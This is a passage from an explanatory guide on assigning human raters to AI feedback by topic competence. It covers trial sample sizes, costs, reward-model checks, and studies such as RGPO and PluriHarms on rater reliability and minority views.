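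*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German on TikTok, includes a small audit of this kind. An expert relabelled 120 items, a tenth of the test set, without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowdworkers more than they agreed with one another, which somewhat supports using their majority label as a standard. But 120 items give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7 percentage points if the true accuracy is 80%.

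### How many answers to settle

Suppose unrouted raters are right 80% of the time and routed raters 85%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of items that specialists must settle in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.85, n is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 items per group and 1,800 in all. Larger differences need far fewer items, about 200 per group for a rise from 80% to 90% and about 60 per group for a rise from 70% to 90%.

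Detecting a five-point gain separately in each of 20 topics would take about 36,000 settled answers. With 100 settled answers per group in each topic, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 80% only if it reached about 93%. The developer should also expect about one false alarm among the 20 topics even if routing changes nothing, so it helps to name the most important topics beforehand.

Specialists make mistakes too. If they get one answer in ten wrong, at random, the measured accuracies become 74% and 78%. The gap shrinks to four points, and the trial needs about 1,800 items per group instead of 900.

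A paired trial, in which each item goes to one routed rater and one unrouted rater, saves most of the specialists' time. When there are only two possible answers and the raters agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the specialists need to settle only the disagreements to compare the two methods. If errors are independent, the routed rater alone is right on 17% of items (0.85 × 0.20) and the unrouted rater alone on 12% (0.15 × 0.80). The trial needs about 900 items, but the specialists settle only about 260 of them, one seventh as many as in an unpaired trial with about the same number of labels.

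The drawback is that those labels cover half as many items. The specialists should also check some of the items the raters agree on, because checking only the disagreements wouldn't show how often both raters make the same mistake.

These calculations apply only to the raters in the trial. Predicting how routing would work with other people requires more raters as well as more items. If ten raters judge the routed items and competence varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, their average has a standard error of 1.6 points however many items they judge.

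### Cost and the reward model

The trial should include a comparison at equal cost, counting gold questions, extra overlap and specialists' time. Suppose a routed label costs $3 with these expenses included and is right 85% of the time, while an unrouted label costs $1 and is right 80% of the time. Each additional correct label then costs $40, since the developer pays $2 more per label and gains one correct label in 20. For the same $3, the developer could buy three unrouted labels for an item. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which is more often than the single routed label.

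More accurate labels also don't guarantee a better reward model. The developer can check this by training a separate reward model on each group's labels, with the same number of labels and the same settings, and testing both on new comparisons that specialists have settled. Training each model several times shows how much its accuracy varies by chance. Specialists can again save time by settling only the comparisons on which the two models disagree.

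The reward models could differ less or more than the labels they were trained on. Correcting random mistakes in the labels may change little, because those mistakes partly cancel out. But if the unrouted raters share a preference for polished wrong answers, correcting even a few percent of the labels could change the reward model a lot. The test set needs to include enough of these answers to detect that change.

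### What researchers have tested on real AI feedback

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have assigned real human raters to AI outputs by their estimated competence in each topic. Some projects come close. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates language models in Russian, assigned panels of experts to particular judging criteria using supervisors' examinations of the raters in each field rather than estimates from peers. When a candidate rater's score differed from the reference answer, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was.

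The most direct test of peer-based estimates on AI feedback is in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026), which introduced Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO weights labels that developers have already collected, but it does not assign items to raters. It also gives each rater a single score instead of one per topic.

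RGPO first fits a Dawid–Skene model with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It drops the comparisons that the model considers ties and averages each rater's accuracy over the three true labels to get a reliability score. The remaining comparisons then receive a weight between 0.5 and 1 according to how strongly the reliable raters agree:

weight = ½ × [tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1]

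H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote in bits, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the vote is evenly split. The constant λ controls how steeply the weight rises. If λ is 1 and five equally reliable raters all agree, the weight is 0.88. If they split three to two, it is 0.51, which is still more than half the weight of a unanimous comparison.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) and its variants SimPO and IPO, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same models on labels computed with equal weight for every rater. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, including some domain experts. The other has 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. The researchers therefore treated each label's position in the data as a rater,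 which gave six "raters" who may each combine several people.

They trained two small, older models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, automatic benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. This table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Dataset and training method | Llama-3-8B, without → with RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, without → with RGPO |
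|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

RGPO scored higher in 32 of the 36 benchmark comparisons, and 15 of those differences were statistically significant. The median gain was only 1.6 percentage points. Every gain above five points came with SimPO, and some of these only recovered part of what the model had lost in training. On Arena-Hard, for instance, Llama-3 scored 36.9% before training, 6.1% after SimPO on HelpSteer2, and 26.1% after the same training with RGPO added.

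Most of the benefit seems to come from the inferred labels. With DPO and Llama-3 on MultiPref, these labels alone raised the length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it to 35.8%. The share of comparisons treated as ties also rose from 12% to 29%, so part of the gain could come from dropping contested comparisons. As a partial check, Huang and colleagues instead dropped the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about, which gave a win rate of 36.1%, compared with 38.3% for the full method.

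These results don't show that the reliability scores measure competence, because the researchers did not compare them with known answers. A few MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few items, a problem that shrinkage is designed to reduce. RGPO also has the same weakness as other scores that depend on agreement. If every rater prefers the answer with the wrong dose, that comparison gets the maximum weight. A language model that judges the benchmark may also favour polished answers, as the raters do.

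Ghiasvand and colleagues ran a more limited test of separate scores for different kinds of work. They extended REALM, which learns each rater's reliability while training a language model, to give each rater one weight per task. With three simulated raters on three question-answering datasets, the largest model reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 54.9% when all labels counted equally. They did not compare this version with one that gave each rater a single weight, so the result doesn't show how much the separate task weights contributed.

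The tests of REALM with real crowdworkers used one weight per rater and labels for online comments and film reviews, not AI outputs. In one test with a single label per comment, REALM raised accuracy at recognising personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%. It made almost no difference on a dataset whose trained raters were about equally good. A routing trial is likewise unlikely to show a gain in topics where the raters differ little in competence.

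### Noise or a minority view

Giving less weight to unreliable raters can remove mistakes, but on questions of value it can also remove opinions. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (April 2026, also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied how judgements of harm change when developers exclude inconsistent raters.

Researchers used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random sets of the same rater's scores. This inconsistency ratio is 0.5 if the variance is 450 within the theme and 900 in the random sets. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

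Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding the more inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix reports fewer changes in simulations with panels of five raters. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, and the two counts together are 18.7%. The 18.6% may combine both experiments, or it may refer to a smaller set of prompts.

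The excluded raters gave systematically lower harm ratings, averaging 13 points below the more consistent half, so excluding them made the combined judgements stricter. There is no answer key for these prompts, so the changed verdicts can't show which group judged better.

Some of the evidence suggests noise. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a nearly identical request worded differently. Overall, 16.7% of ratings on pairs with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. Age, education, politics and other traits explained little of why some raters were more inconsistent than others, so the filter does not seem to target one demographic group.

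But people can hold a minority view without belonging to a demographic minority, and the inconsistency ratio is a poor way to tell such a view from noise because it doesn't test whether someone judges the same prompt the same way twice. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm looks consistent. One who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 90 to a request for instructions looks inconsistent, but may be paying more attention to the difference between the prompts.

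Other research gives reasons to worry about excluding minority views. *PluriHarms* found that raters' education and experience of toxic content, together with the prompt itself, explained systematic disagreement about harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the rules that different groups of raters follow when they call something unsafe. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged items the majority had called safe, and a model trained on the majority's labels would not learn these concerns.

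The paper suggests adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's, but its rules can only make an item count as more unsafe. The remedy would do nothing for people who consider something acceptable when the majority doesn't, and in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, the excluded raters were the more permissive ones.

Repeating some items is a better way to tell unstable answers from minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, and at least 15 to 20 per person, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. A rater with a firm minority view will usually give the same answer again, while someone guessing between two answers has a 2% chance of matching their earlier choices on 15 or more of 20 items.

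Stable answers can still be wrong. The two novices with the same misconception about painkillers would repeat their mistake, so factual questions also need gold answers. A competent rater can also give unstable answers when an item offers little to judge. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and the developer could drop that item without dropping the rater.

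On questions of value, it is reasonable to exclude ratings only when a rater's answers are unstable or the rater fails attention checks, and to keep ratings from people who consistently disagree with the others. The developer can then calculate the result with and without the excluded ratings and have people review the items whose verdict changes. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency improves the reward model.

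### When the best rater is close to guessing

Routing can only choose among the raters a developer has. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. The study used 45 pairs of ideas across five topics, and five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each topic. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic. The correct answers came from published experiments, so they did not depend on the experts' opinions.

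The majority of five experts was right on only 48.9% of the pairs. Individual experts agreed with that majority 75.1% of the time, only about six points more than the 69% expected from five people guessing independently. Agreement from guessing is that high because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

Choosing the most accurate researcher in each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%. The study chose these researchers using the same pairs on which it scored them, so 60.0% is the highest accuracy it could have reached by sending each topic to one researcher, and it may reflect only chance. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best will get about 69% right on average. The researchers' predictions were not fully independent, which lowers that figure, but 60.0% is still not evidence that a developer could have found a reliable expert in advance.

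A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on earlier research results was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs. That is two more pairs than the best researchers got right, too small a difference to show that the model was better. Running the experiment is the dependable way to answer this kind of question. Likewise, a developer who finds that every rater in a topic is close to guessing on gold questions should look for another source of evidence, such as running the code or checking a database, before spending more on routing.

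### Warning signs in operation

A successful trial doesn't guarantee that routing will keep working, because raters, prompts and models continue to change. The developer can watch for these signs in each topic:

| Warning sign | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters share fewer and fewer items | Most items now go to a single rater | Restore the overlap before updating anyone's estimate |
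| Agreement rises while accuracy on audited items falls | Raters use the same chatbot or flawed guideline, or the system has removed dissenters | Have specialists settle unanimous answers as well as disputed ones |
| One group loses influence | A real difference in skill, poor estimates or different values | Check the group's dissenting labels on questions of fact, and restore its votes on questions of value |
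| Randomly chosen raters do as well as routed ones | Outdated estimates, or raters who hardly differ | Test the raters again, or stop routing in that topic |

Overlap between raters can shrink even in a carefully planned project. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, all six raters labelled every item in the 200-item pilot. In the main round, 3,800 of the 4,750 items had only one label, so agreement could be measured only on the remaining fifth. A developer should track the number of shared items for each topic, because the total can be large even when one topic has almost none.

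Agreement can rise without the work improving. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that a project can reach a high agreement score by removing the raters or labels that differ, so the developer also needs audited answers. With an audit of 100 settled items a month, reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 85% to 80% would take about nine months of data before the drop and nine months after it. Auditing more items in a few important topics would make it possible to detect drops in those topics sooner.

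To measure a group's influence, the developer can recalculate the combined labels without that group's votes. If hardly any labels change, the group has little influence, even if its members still do a fifth of the work. This can happen when the system gives their votes low weights or deletes the labels that differ most from the rest. The developer should repeat the calculation for groups of raters who vote alike, since a group with a shared opinion may not match any demographic category.

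The exploration items in the routing procedure can serve as a small permanent trial. Specialists can settle the disagreements between the usual rater and the randomly chosen ones, and see whose labels were right more often. With accuracies of 85% and 80%, 200 exploration items would produce about 58 disagreements between the usual rater and any one of the others. A reliable result needs 260, so the developer would have to combine several batches before deciding that routing had stopped helping.
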